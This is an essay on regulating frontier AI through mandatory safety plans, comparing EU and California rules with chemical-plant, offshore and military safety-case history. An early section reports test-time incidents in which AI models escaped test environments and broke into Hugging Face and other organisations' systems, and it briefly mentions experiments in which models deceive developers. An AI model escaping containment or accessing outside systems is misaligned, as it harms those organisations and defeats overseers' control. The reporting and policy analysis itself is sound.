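The AI Office needs staff to use these powers. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. A team that size can examine a few models closely but would struggle to check every report from every developer.

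### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

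By then the office had a harder case to consider, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) recounts a similar incident that Google disclosed in September, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies.

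The Commission first responded with a warning. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers had to get their models under control and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

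*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) revealed on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, did not name the companies but said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

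In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), as of 6 December a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced a fine or a recall.

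The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to them. Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this argument some support because the duty to mitigate extends to risks from a model's *development*, and the code also covers the time before release. But neither point settles how far the exemption reaches. If it covers everything that happens in a test, the AI Office will have little power over escapes from laboratories, however badly the developer planned for them.

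### How the EU approach differs from California's

Developers that follow the code send the AI Office the full text of their safety plans and a report on each model, and the office can ask for more information. Its staff can therefore notice a weak threshold or an unconvincing test before anyone is hurt, if they have time to look. In California, no official has to read a developer's plan.

The public has less information than the AI Office. Article 55 protects trade secrets and other information that developers give the authorities, and it does not require developers to publish a plan. An employee or journalist can compare a company's conduct only with the parts of its plan that it makes public. California's law partly fills this gap for the largest developers, because people in Europe can also read the frameworks they publish to comply with it. Outsiders still cannot see the detailed test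 results and samples that developers give the AI Office.

The duty to mitigate systemic risks lets a regulator argue that a company broke the law even if it followed its own safety plan. Suppose the company with the hacking model promises only a simple filter, runs it as promised, and then learns that criminals get past it every day. California's attorney general would have no broken promise to pursue. The EU's AI Office could still argue that the company failed to mitigate a systemic risk.

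If the company instead skips a promised test but the model turns out to be well protected, California's attorney general can seek a penalty for the skipped test alone. The EU Act does not make breaking one's own plan a separate offence, so the AI Office would probably have to show that skipping the test also breached Article 55, for instance because the company had not evaluated the model properly. The skipped test would still count against a company that had relied on the code to prove its compliance.

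### Planning duties for high-risk systems

The Act also imposes planning duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Article 9 requires a risk management system, a continuous process in which the provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, adopts measures against them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 17 requires a quality management system with written procedures, including for design, testing, data, incident reporting and staff responsibilities. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed these rules. 高 reports that they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. According to the European Commission, the amendment also dropped the idea of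 a uniform plan for monitoring systems after sale, which leaves providers more freedom to design their own.

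## When does it make sense to let firms write their own rules?

A legislature that lets firms write their own rules gives up some control over what the rules contain. Coglianese and Lazer argue that this can be worthwhile when a regulator can neither name the right safeguard nor measure the result she wants. They reason that if information were free, she could write the ideal rule for every factory and revise it whenever the machinery changed, and any type of rule would work. In practice her budget is limited, so she should choose the type that achieves a given level of safety at the lowest total cost to her and the firms.

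### The two conditions

Prescriptive rules are more practical when most firms use similar equipment and that equipment changes slowly, because the regulator can study the problem once and require the same safeguard everywhere. Even if the firms are identical, a prescriptive rule soon goes out of date if they all replace their technology every year.

The cost of a performance standard depends on how easily the regulator can measure the harm, or something closely tied to it. For example, a regulator can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, without measuring them at the chimney.

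| | Results are cheap to measure | Results are costly or impossible to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms are alike and technology is stable** | Prescriptive rule or performance standard | Prescriptive rule |
| **Firms differ or technology changes quickly** | Performance standard (car emissions) | Duty to plan (food processing, chemical plants, probably frontier AI) |

A performance standard suits car emissions because laboratories can measure exhaust, and because manufacturers use different engines and keep redesigning them. American law also holds manufacturers to what they put in writing. A manufacturer needs a certificate to sell its cars, and its application lists the specifications likely to affect emissions. Braithwaite describes a case in which a court upheld penalties against Chrysler for departing from some of these specifications, despite the company's argument that its cars still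 met the federal limits. Under California's AI law, a developer can similarly be penalized for skipping a safety test it committed to, even if no harm results.

Food processing is harder to regulate. Inspectors cannot detect bacteria by looking at and smelling carcasses, and laboratory results can arrive after a plant has had to ship its fresh meat. The plants also vary widely. When the US Food and Drug Administration wrote a rule for fruit juice alone, it noted that no two processors used the same source of ingredients or the same technique.

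These problems are more severe at chemical plants. No laboratory test shows whether a plant handles its chemicals safely, and a badly run plant can go for years without an accident. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, the main federal rule on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 sites, from drug factories to sewage works.

A regulator can also prescribe measures for one part of a problem and require a plan for another. In AI, for instance, she might prescribe some measures to protect model weights from theft, because developers can borrow established security practices, but require a plan for the risk of losing control of a model.

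Plans do not necessarily work in the cases where the table shows that other rules fail. Coglianese and Lazer admit that the conditions that stop a regulator from prescribing safeguards or measuring results may also make it hard for her to recognise good management. The hazards that only the firm has the expertise to spot are also the easiest for it to leave out of its plan.

### Braithwaite's reasons

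Besides the shortage of government inspectors, Braithwaite pointed to things that companies can do better than the state, such as writing rules that fit their own circumstances. In Australia, health officials wanted slaughterhouses to wash their floors regularly, while safety officials wanted the floors dry because workers carried knives. The agencies could not agree on a rule for the whole industry. Braithwaite suggested that each slaughterhouse write its own rules in consultation with its workers. The agencies could then accept a compromise at one slaughterhouse without setting a precedent for the others.

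Company rules can also change faster than national ones. When researchers discover that a chemical causes cancer, a national rule may take years, because each industry that uses the chemical has different objections to the draft. Under Braithwaite's scheme, the government would tell every company to tighten its own rules at once. Willing firms would start protecting people immediately, even if the agency had to argue with reluctant ones for a long time.

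Braithwaite also expected a company's own staff to catch more breaches than government inspectors would. At one American drug company's Australian subsidiary, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and usually stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and employees knew in advance. Company inspectors can also set traps. One manager suspected that his laboratory staff would dismiss a low test result as an error and record the drug as full strength, so he slipped in weak samples to see whether they reported them. A government inspector had no legal power to do this. These examples come from Braithwaite's visits and interviews at large companies, so they show what internal inspectors can do, but inspectors may usually do less.

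Braithwaite conceded that letting companies write their own rules has several weaknesses. Approving rules company by company takes officials' time. In American coal mining, most plans for roof supports, dust and ventilation took a couple of working days to approve, but an unusual one could take thirty. Companies may also find it easier to influence officials when a rule covers only one site, because campaigners who would fight a weak national limit may not notice a weak permit for a single factory. Braithwaite therefore thought that some limits, such as the maximum level of dust in coal mines, should be national and non-negotiable, and that a mine that could not meet the dust limit should close.

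Braithwaite's most serious concession was that companies would write rules that helped them evade the spirit of the law, and that their lawyers would study the wording more closely than any official. He wrote that there could be "no satisfactory answer" to this, except that companies evade government rules too. He suspected that short, specific rules would be harder to evade than complicated general ones, but he had no data to settle the question.

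### The enforcement pyramid

A regulator also needs a way to respond when a firm writes a poor plan or ignores a good one. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a pyramid of responses. As *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* explains, officials always begin at the base, where they try to persuade firms and appeal to their sense of responsibility. If that fails, they move up through stronger measures, such as warnings and fines, and use coercion only as a last resort. The base is widest because most cases should end there.

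Persuasion works partly because heavier sanctions exist. Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, argues that taxpayers know the authority can coerce them, so it usually does not have to. But a regulator whose only sanction is to close a company down will seldom dare to use it, and the company knows this. Her threats are more believable if she can raise the pressure gradually.

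The EU's AI Office has most of an enforcement pyramid, from requests for information up to fines and recalls. California can do little more than have its attorney general sue for a penalty.

Gradual escalation also takes time, so it suits a factory that leaks a little every month better than an AI model whose first serious failure could be catastrophic. For such a model, the regulator has to escalate in response to poor planning, such as a skipped test, before anyone is hurt.

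### The case for planning duties in AI

Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed rules. AI includes software that drives cars, screens for cancer, recommends videos and writes text. Its failures can come from the data, the training, the hardware or the way people use it, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have catalogued more than 1,000 risks. Coglianese and Crum compare fixed rules to guardrails, which help only if someone knows where the road goes. They prefer regulation that works like a leash, which lets a dog explore while a person holds the other end.

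A simple ban can fail to work or even backfire in these conditions. If a regulator forbids developers to use race as a variable, a model may still discriminate by postcode, and the ban could make it harder for the developer to check for this. Performance standards have limits too, because nobody can list every harmful output of a general-purpose model. Coglianese and Crum accept that such standards still work for narrow products, such as automatic brakes in cars.

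They illustrate the value of planning with a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark street. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. This is speculation, but it shows that they want a planning duty to make somebody look for failures before they happen. They also warn that firms may merely "go through the motions", so they want auditors to check the work and think a regulator might need to approve the plans for riskier systems.

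Coglianese has been more cautious about relying on this approach in other work. He and Nash concluded in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that its results were unlikely to be large or reliable enough for it to be the main way to protect the environment.

### How well frontier AI fits

Much of Coglianese and Crum's evidence concerns AI in general, whereas the American state laws cover only the developers of the largest models and only catastrophic risks. These developers are few and fairly alike. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten such firms in the United States. They also note that OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, in September 2024, and that practically all the other frontier companies then adopted the same approach.

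A regulator with ten similar firms could get to know each of them, which is impossible with 25,000 chemical sites. If each plan took thirty working days to review, as the most unusual mine plans did, ten plans would take 300 working days, or less than a year's work for two officials. An AI plan is probably harder to judge than a plan for a mine's roof supports. Even so, the number of firms is not a good reason to do without advance approval.

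The release of o1 also shows how quickly a rule can go out of date. That same month, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that covered models according to the computing power used to train them. A smaller version of o1, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but according to Ball and Ramakrishnan it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

Frontier AI therefore belongs in the bottom row of the table mainly because the technology changes, and less because the firms differ. This weakens the case against prescriptive rules. When firms are very different, a single rule fits some of them badly from the start, but a rule for similar firms can work until the technology changes, if someone has the power and expertise to update it.

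Frontier AI resembles the chemical industry in how hard it is to measure whether safety plans work. Suppose that each of ten developers has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year if its plan is good and a 1 per cent chance if its plan is bad. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90 per cent if all the plans are good and 37 per cent if all of them are bad, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that the plans worked.

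Regulators could test models for dangerous abilities instead of counting catastrophes, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that researchers disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. For example, researchers dispute whether experiments in which models deceive their developers predict what models will do in ordinary use. If better tests settled such disputes, performance standards would become more practical and the case for relying on safety plans would weaken.

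A deeper problem is that developers may not know how to control the risk. Coglianese and Lazer assume that a firm can generally work out how to reduce a harm more easily than the government can. Engineers in a chemical plant, for example, usually know which valve prevents an explosion. But Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and he doubts anyone will ever solve these problems perfectly.

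Developers know more about their models than officials do, which is a good reason to make them do the analysis. But doing the analysis does not guarantee that a model is safe. If nobody knows how to control a risk, a conscientious developer can write an honest plan, follow it and still cause a disaster. The right plan might then be not to build the model, but a developer has little reason to promise that.

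### When competition pulls developers away from the public interest

Requiring firms to write their own safety plans works best when they want roughly what the public wants. A food company known for making people ill will not last long, so it has its own reasons to keep food safe. But investigators often struggle to trace contamination to a particular plant, which weakens the incentive. Coglianese and Lazer warn that if the regulator cannot judge the quality of the planning, firms will tend to choose the plans that cost them least.

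AI developers also have reasons to avoid a disaster, which could bankrupt them, but competition can outweigh those reasons. Suppose a developer could delay a model by three months to run extra tests that would reduce the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. The tests would be worth $1 billion to the public. If the company is worth $20 billion, its owners cannot lose more than that, so the tests would be worth at most $200 million to them. If the delay would cost the company $500 million in profits lost to rivals, its owners do better if it releases the model immediately.

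If every developer had to run the same tests, customers could not switch to a rival that had skipped them, so each company would lose much less business from the delay. Under separate plans, each company binds only itself, and the strictest one risks losing the most business. Some customers may prefer a cautious developer, but the victims of a catastrophe may not be customers. This is a strong argument for requiring all developers to meet a common minimum in addition to following their own plans, like the national dust limit that Braithwaite wanted for coal mines. A minimum set by one state or country would still leave developers exposed to competitors it does not cover.

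### Starting with principles and moving to rules

Regulators can change their approach over time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that they start with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier AI systems be safe and secure, and add specific rules where they already can. Regulators and third parties would closely oversee how developers applied the principles, while governments urgently built their own expertise. Regulators would probably later replace more of the principles with rules, such as a fixed protocol for testing dangerous abilities.

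The best argument for letting developers write their own safety plans first, and setting specific rules later, is that safety methods are still immature. A detailed rule written now could lock in a poor test and encourage developers to meet its requirements without making their systems safer. However, specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, so regulators should prefer them once they know what to require.

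A broad principle also gives the regulator grounds to object to a weak plan. The EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks does this, so it is closer to what Schuett and colleagues propose than California's law is.

They list seven assumptions behind their advice and say that stricter reliance on rules might be better if these are wrong. They assume that developers do not want what the public wants, which helps explain why they insist on close oversight. A more doubtful assumption is that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Coglianese and Lazer's warning about recognising good management applies here, because an official who doesn't know which test to require may not know whether the company's own test is adequate. The sequence also depends on governments hiring the experts. If they don't, the vague first stage could become permanent.

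### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan focus instead on whom the law should cover. They would apply it to companies that spend heavily on advanced AI, for example at least $1 billion a year on research and development. A threshold based on training compute raises questions such as whether to count computing power used to generate training data or lost in failed runs, and companies could exploit the answers to keep their models just below the threshold. A law that applied only to models with dangerous properties would be worse, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

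A duty that covers the whole company can also deal with risks that do not belong to any one model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A capable model that knows nothing about biological weapons could become dangerous if it worked with a weaker model that knows about them.

Companies might split up their spending to avoid a law that covers only the biggest spenders, but Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan have no good answer to the possibility that dangerous capabilities will spread to small developers. Ball estimated in 2025 that the cost of a given capability falls about tenfold within roughly a year, so such a law may not contain a danger for long.

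The proposal is compatible with management-based regulation. It lists options ranging from public disclosure, through mandatory risk plans, to the constant inspections that nuclear power plants face, but doesn't endorse any particular duty. California measures a company's size by its revenue, so a start-up that spent $2 billion on research before earning anything would be exempt from the duty to write a plan. A threshold based on spending would cover it.

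Ball and Ramakrishnan offer another reason to regulate frontier developers. They think the main task for now may be to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. On this view, a safety plan can be useful even if it does not make a model safer, as long as it reveals what the developer has learned. A plan that only promises "appropriate" tests would not reveal that either.

In his own paper, Ball goes further and would hand much of the oversight to several private bodies authorised by the government. Developers could choose whether to join one, and those who joined and met its standards would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball hopes that competition between these bodies would reveal which methods of oversight work best. They could also compete by being lenient, so he includes safeguards against that.

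## Did mandatory safety plans prevent accidents in chemical plants and on oil platforms?

Reported accidents at American chemical sites fell by about a fifth after the federal government began to require safety plans. It is unclear from the records how much of the fall the plans caused, or how much actual accidents fell. Britain has stricter rules for oil platforms, whose operators may not start work until the regulator has accepted their safety plan. No British platform has since had a disaster as large as the one that led to that law, though other safety measures began at about the same time. In both countries, people have still died from hazards that a safety plan should have controlled.

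### Two American rules

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A smaller release from the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, soon made Americans worry about their own factories. In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people and caused more than $1 billion in losses. *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007) traces two federal rules to these accidents, one to protect workers and the other to protect the public. Congress ordered both in 1990.

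The rule for workers came first. In 1992, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, issued *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents*. It applies to plants that hold more than a set quantity of a listed chemical. An employer must first compile what it knows about its chemicals and equipment, including what would happen if someone mixed the wrong materials by mistake. It must then analyse the hazards and write operating instructions.

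OSHA's *Process Safety Management*, a guide to the rule, also lists duties for the daily running of the plant: training, equipment maintenance, permits for welding and other "hot work", a safety review before start-up, and the investigation of incidents. Under "management of change", the firm must assess a new chemical, part or procedure before introducing it. The firm must also audit itself every three years, and may use its own staff to do so. The rule does not require it to report accidents to OSHA.

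The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its rule to protect the public, the Risk Management Program, in 1996. It incorporates OSHA's safety practices and adds an estimate of how far a worst-case release would spread, a five-year accident history and an emergency plan agreed with local responders. The firm must make a named person or position responsible for the program overall. It sends the EPA a summary at least every five years but doesn't need the agency's approval to operate. The public had fairly free access to the worst-case estimates until the government restricted it after the attacks of September 2001.

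The EPA sets three levels of requirements, which are stricter for more dangerous processes. According to the EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a plant's operator has few duties for a process if its worst-case release wouldn't reach anywhere people live, study or work, and it has caused no harm off-site in the past five years. The strictest level is almost identical to OSHA's rule.

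### How engineers analyse one reactor

Both rules centre on the process hazard analysis. OSHA lets firms choose among several methods. One common choice is the hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through a plant part by part and asks how each part could operate differently from its design. The team must include someone who knows the method and an employee with experience of the process.

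For example, workers might slowly feed one liquid into another in a vessel. The reaction gives off heat, which cold water in a surrounding jacket carries away, and a stirrer keeps the liquids mixed. The team applies a list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", to each flow and condition.

The team might begin with "no cooling water", which could happen if a pump failed or someone left a valve shut after maintenance. The liquid would then heat up, speeding up the reaction and releasing more heat until the pressure burst the vessel. Next the team lists the safeguards. A high-temperature alarm should warn the operator, but the drawings might show that the alarm and the water pump share a power supply, so one power cut would remove both the cooling and the warning. The team would then recommend a valve that shuts off the feed automatically if the vessel gets too hot or the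 power fails.

Then it considers "no stirring". If the stirrer stops, the incoming liquid collects without reacting, so the temperature stays normal and the new valve stays open. If an operator then notices and switches the stirrer back on, the collected liquid reacts all at once. So the valve must also close when the stirrer stops, and the instructions must tell operators not to restart the stirrer until an engineer has checked the vessel.

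The firm has to resolve each recommendation, record what it did and repeat the analysis every five years. OSHA also requires equipment to comply with good engineering practice, so the rule covers more than planning. But the rule sets no limit on the chance of an explosion, so an inspector can more easily prove that the team never considered the stirrer than that it underestimated the danger.

### What the accident records show

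OSHA predicted that its rule would reduce the risk of accidents by 80 per cent within six to ten years. The EPA thought this optimistic and assumed that OSHA's rule would reduce the risk by 50 per cent and that its own would add another 25 percentage points.

Kleindorfer and colleagues used the accident histories that firms sent to the EPA to test whether safety plans prevented accidents. For 10,446 sites that filed plans in both 1999–2000 and 2004–2005, they compared the two filings, each of which covered the previous five years.

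| | First filing | Second filing |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with reportable consequences | 1,139 | 894 |
| Accidents that injured workers or contractors | 761 | 540 |
| Accidents with consequences off-site | 325 | 305 |
| Deaths on-site | 32 | 47 |

Accidents with consequences fell by 21.5 per cent. Almost all of the decline was in accidents that injured workers. The EPA had written its rule mainly to protect people outside the plants, but the fall in accidents that harmed people or property off-site was small and could be due to chance.

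Even the improvement for workers may partly reflect changes in reporting. About 94 per cent of the fall in reported accidents came from those that only injured workers, damaged the site, or both. Managers have more discretion over whether to count a minor injury than over whether to report an evacuation. Kleindorfer and colleagues cite other research that attributed 83 per cent of a national fall in workplace injuries to changes in OSHA's record-keeping rules. They conclude that looser reporting could explain some or all of the decline at chemical sites.

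Other evidence suggests that the programme improved safety. The sites held larger stocks of dangerous chemicals in the second period, and the industry produced more, so even an unchanged number of accidents would have been an improvement. Some firms had also left the programme by keeping smaller stocks or switching to safer materials, such as water treatment works that gave up chlorine gas. A comparison of sites that stayed in the programme leaves out that benefit.

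More seriously, the study has no comparison group. Every site was subject to the EPA's rule, and OSHA's rule had already been in force for years when the first period began. Better technology could have produced the same fall without any rule.

Rare disasters make the records harder still to interpret. Kleindorfer and colleagues added up the change in deaths, injuries and property damage, using the EPA's value of $5.4 million for each death. Over five years, in 1996 dollars, they found

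66.4 million (less damage) + 4.2 million (fewer injuries) − 81.0 million (15 more deaths) = −10.4 million dollars.

On this measure, the benefit across 10,446 sites over ten years was slightly below zero, before counting what firms spent on compliance. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and accounts for the entire increase in deaths. Without it, the same calculation would show a gain of around $70 million. Kleindorfer and colleagues refused to exclude the explosion as an outlier, because the rule exists to prevent such accidents.

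The evidence from Europe is no more encouraging. Kleindorfer and colleagues cite an analysis that found no significant fall in major accidents over 10 to 20 years in the EU, which has a similar law, the Seveso II Directive. They suggest that management systems may prevent fewer accidents than their supporters believe, or that many firms may have plans but no effective systems, and they favour the second explanation. It is plausible but hard to disprove, since after any accident an investigator can find something that the firm's system should have caught.

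### Texas City

The Texas City explosion fits the second explanation well. On 23 March 2005, workers were restarting a distillation tower about 170 feet tall. They pumped in liquid for hours with the outlet valve shut. A faulty gauge showed less than 10 feet of liquid at the bottom of the tower. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot regulate, later calculated that the level had actually reached 158 feet. A separate alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed into a disposal drum, shot out of a stack that opened straight into the air, and formed a cloud of vapour that caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people, all contractors in or near temporary office trailers, and injured 180 others.

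BP had procedures for nearly every step of this. It required a safety review before start-up, but nobody carried one out. Staff had reported faults in the gauge and other instruments, but BP started the unit without repairing them. BP also required a risk assessment before anyone put trailers so close to the unit, but contractors moved in before staff had completed it. The liquid had also risen above the permitted level in most earlier start-ups. Operators had come to treat this as normal, and managers did not investigate it as a warning.

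At the Board's urging, BP paid for an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. The panel reported in 2007 that all five had serious weaknesses in process safety. BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries, such as slips and cuts, as a sign that its plants were safe, but a refinery can prevent most of these injuries and still be at high risk of an explosion. BP's audits could also miss such dangers, because they mainly checked whether the management systems required by law were in place, not whether they worked.

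OSHA had not discovered the gap either. The Chemical Safety Board found that in the previous decade OSHA had made very few of the long, planned inspections that could have shown whether a plant was following its programme. It had concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates, so it gave little attention to a refinery with few minor injuries.

In September 2005, after the deaths, BP agreed to correct the hazards and pay OSHA $21.3 million, then the largest fine in the agency's history and about 0.1 per cent of the company's profit that year. Inspectors returned in 2009, and OSHA proposed another $87.4 million in fines, including $56.7 million for 270 failures to make the promised corrections. The rest was for 439 new violations that OSHA called wilful. BP contested the fines, then paid $50.6 million in 2010 for the uncorrected hazards and settled most of the other charges for about $13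 million in 2012. Separately, a BP subsidiary pleaded guilty to a felony under the law that authorised the EPA's rule and paid $50 million.

In the 2005 settlement, BP made specific promises to OSHA, and the agency could prove that BP had broken them. Braithwaite expected written company rules to give regulators this advantage. But it helped OSHA only after the agency went back to check, and by then BP had operated the refinery for four years.

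### Piper Alpha and the safety case

Britain's stricter system also began with a disaster. On 6 July 1988, maintenance workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, removed a safety valve from a pump's pipework and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know the valve was missing, because its paperwork was separate from the pump's. When another pump failed, they started this one. Gas liquids leaked past the plate and exploded. Neighbouring platforms kept sending oil towards the fire, and then gas pipelines burst beneath the crew. The disaster killed 167 people.

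Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha explosion and reported in 1990. The platform had a formal permit system for maintenance, but Cullen found that workers routinely departed from it. A government inspector had visited only weeks before the explosion and found little wrong. Cullen thought such inspections were too superficial to test whether a platform was safe. The inspectors also worked for the Department of Energy, which was responsible for promoting oil production. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, and adopted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations.

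The most important of these was the safety case, which became a legal requirement in 1992. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that an installation is safe enough to operate. The operator must show that it has identified all the hazards that could cause a major accident, that its management system can control them, and that the crew could shelter and escape if the controls failed. It must also show that it has reduced the risks to as low as is reasonably practicable. In British law, this means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

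Suppose a new valve would remove a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 50 people, on a platform with 20 years of life left. The valve would prevent one death on average:

20 × 0.001 × 50 = 1.

If a valve would prevent one death and the regulator values that at £2 million, the operator must install the valve if it costs £1 million. The operator would probably also have to install it at £3 million, because that is not grossly more than the benefit, but could refuse at £50 million. An American plant has to analyse the same hazard, but OSHA's rule contains no comparable test of how far the plant must reduce the risk.

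The regulator's specialists read the safety case and question the operator about it. The platform may not operate until they accept it. The operator must then follow the procedures in it and get acceptance again before making a material change. California's AI law, by contrast, lets a developer change its plan without anyone's consent. British inspectors can also issue a notice that stops dangerous work immediately, without going to court.

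No British platform has had a fire or explosion on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because disasters of that size were also rare before then. Regulators therefore also count releases of oil and gas, since any large leak could cause a similar disaster if it ignited.

Reported releases have declined over the long run, but not steadily. The Health and Safety Executive counted 61 major or significant releases in 2008–2009 and 85 the following year. In 2018 it told operators in a letter that several recent leaks had nearly caused disasters. The counts also depend on honest reporting and on how many platforms are working, and many of Britain's oldest fields have closed.

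Soon after the Piper Alpha disaster, a prescriptive rule separate from the safety case also required platforms to fit emergency valves that can cut off the pipelines connected to them. Burning gas from such pipelines had destroyed much of the platform. In a similar fire today, those valves might save more lives than the safety case, and the leak figures do not distinguish their effects.

### The Nimrod's safety case

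A safety case can also become an empty document. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated for the government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably leaked into a compartment containing a very hot air duct. The danger had been part of the design for decades.

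The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared between 2001 and 2005. This was the best chance to notice the duct. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years, and treated the work as filling in forms. The analysis wrongly rated a fire in the compartment as very unlikely. BAE left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, but let the ministry believe it had finished the job. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without examining it properly, and the ministry's project team then accepted it.

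On paper, the Nimrod had everything a good scheme needs, including an expert author, an independent reviewer and formal approval. But the team that approved the safety case was also responsible for keeping the aircraft in service, and BAE and QinetiQ both depended on the ministry for business. Nobody who could ground the Nimrod had an incentive to look for safety problems. An offshore operator, by contrast, has to persuade a regulator that gains nothing from the oil.

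Haddon-Cave still thought that safety cases were worth having. He wanted them to be short, focused on the main dangers and written by the people who operate the equipment. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", because someone who sets out to show that an aircraft is safe tends to collect evidence that it is. AI developers are tempted to do the same when they have to explain why a model is ready for release.

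### The American rules in 2026

OSHA's rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119), has changed little since 1992. In August 2026 its stated purpose in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, was still to prevent or minimise the consequences of catastrophic releases. California imposed a stricter rule on its refineries in 2017.

The EPA's programme has changed with each administration. The agency strengthened it in 2017, withdrew most of the new accident-prevention duties in 2019 and strengthened it again in 2024. In February 2026 the agency proposed to undo much of the 2024 rule. *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that the existing requirements apply until the agency issues a final rule, which it expected to do in late 2026.

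The 2024 rule makes many refineries and chemical plants look for safer technologies and alternatives. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026) notes that the EPA's proposal would end this duty for existing facilities. The duty would still apply to some newly built processes. The EPA estimates that the whole proposal would save firms about $235 million to $240 million a year, mostly because they would not have to put safer technology into use.

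The EPA has also proposed either abolishing the third-party audits that the 2024 rule requires or keeping them only for sites that have two accidents within five years. The California Attorney General objected that self-auditing may not be enough to prevent accidents, and that poor audits had contributed to several. The second option has some logic, since 224 of the 1,008 facilities that reported any accident accounted for nearly half of the 1,517 accidents, according to EPA slides in the document archive ToxicDocs. But the other 784 facilities had one accident each, and an audit required only after a second accident cannot prevent a catastrophic first one.

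According to Spencer Fane, the proposal would also remove employees' authority under the EPA's rule to stop work, and firms would no longer have to document why they rejected recommendations from their hazard analyses. Without those records, anyone inspecting a plant would find it harder to tell whether the firm had considered a recommendation and rejected it or had ignored it.

The EPA defends the proposal by arguing that accidental releases fell significantly between 2014 and 2023, before the 2024 rule could have had any effect. Jeff Ruch of Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a campaign group, replies in Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* that the agency has no data showing that firms' prevention plans caused the fall. He is right that the data is missing, and the same objection applies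 to anyone who credits the plans with the earlier decline.

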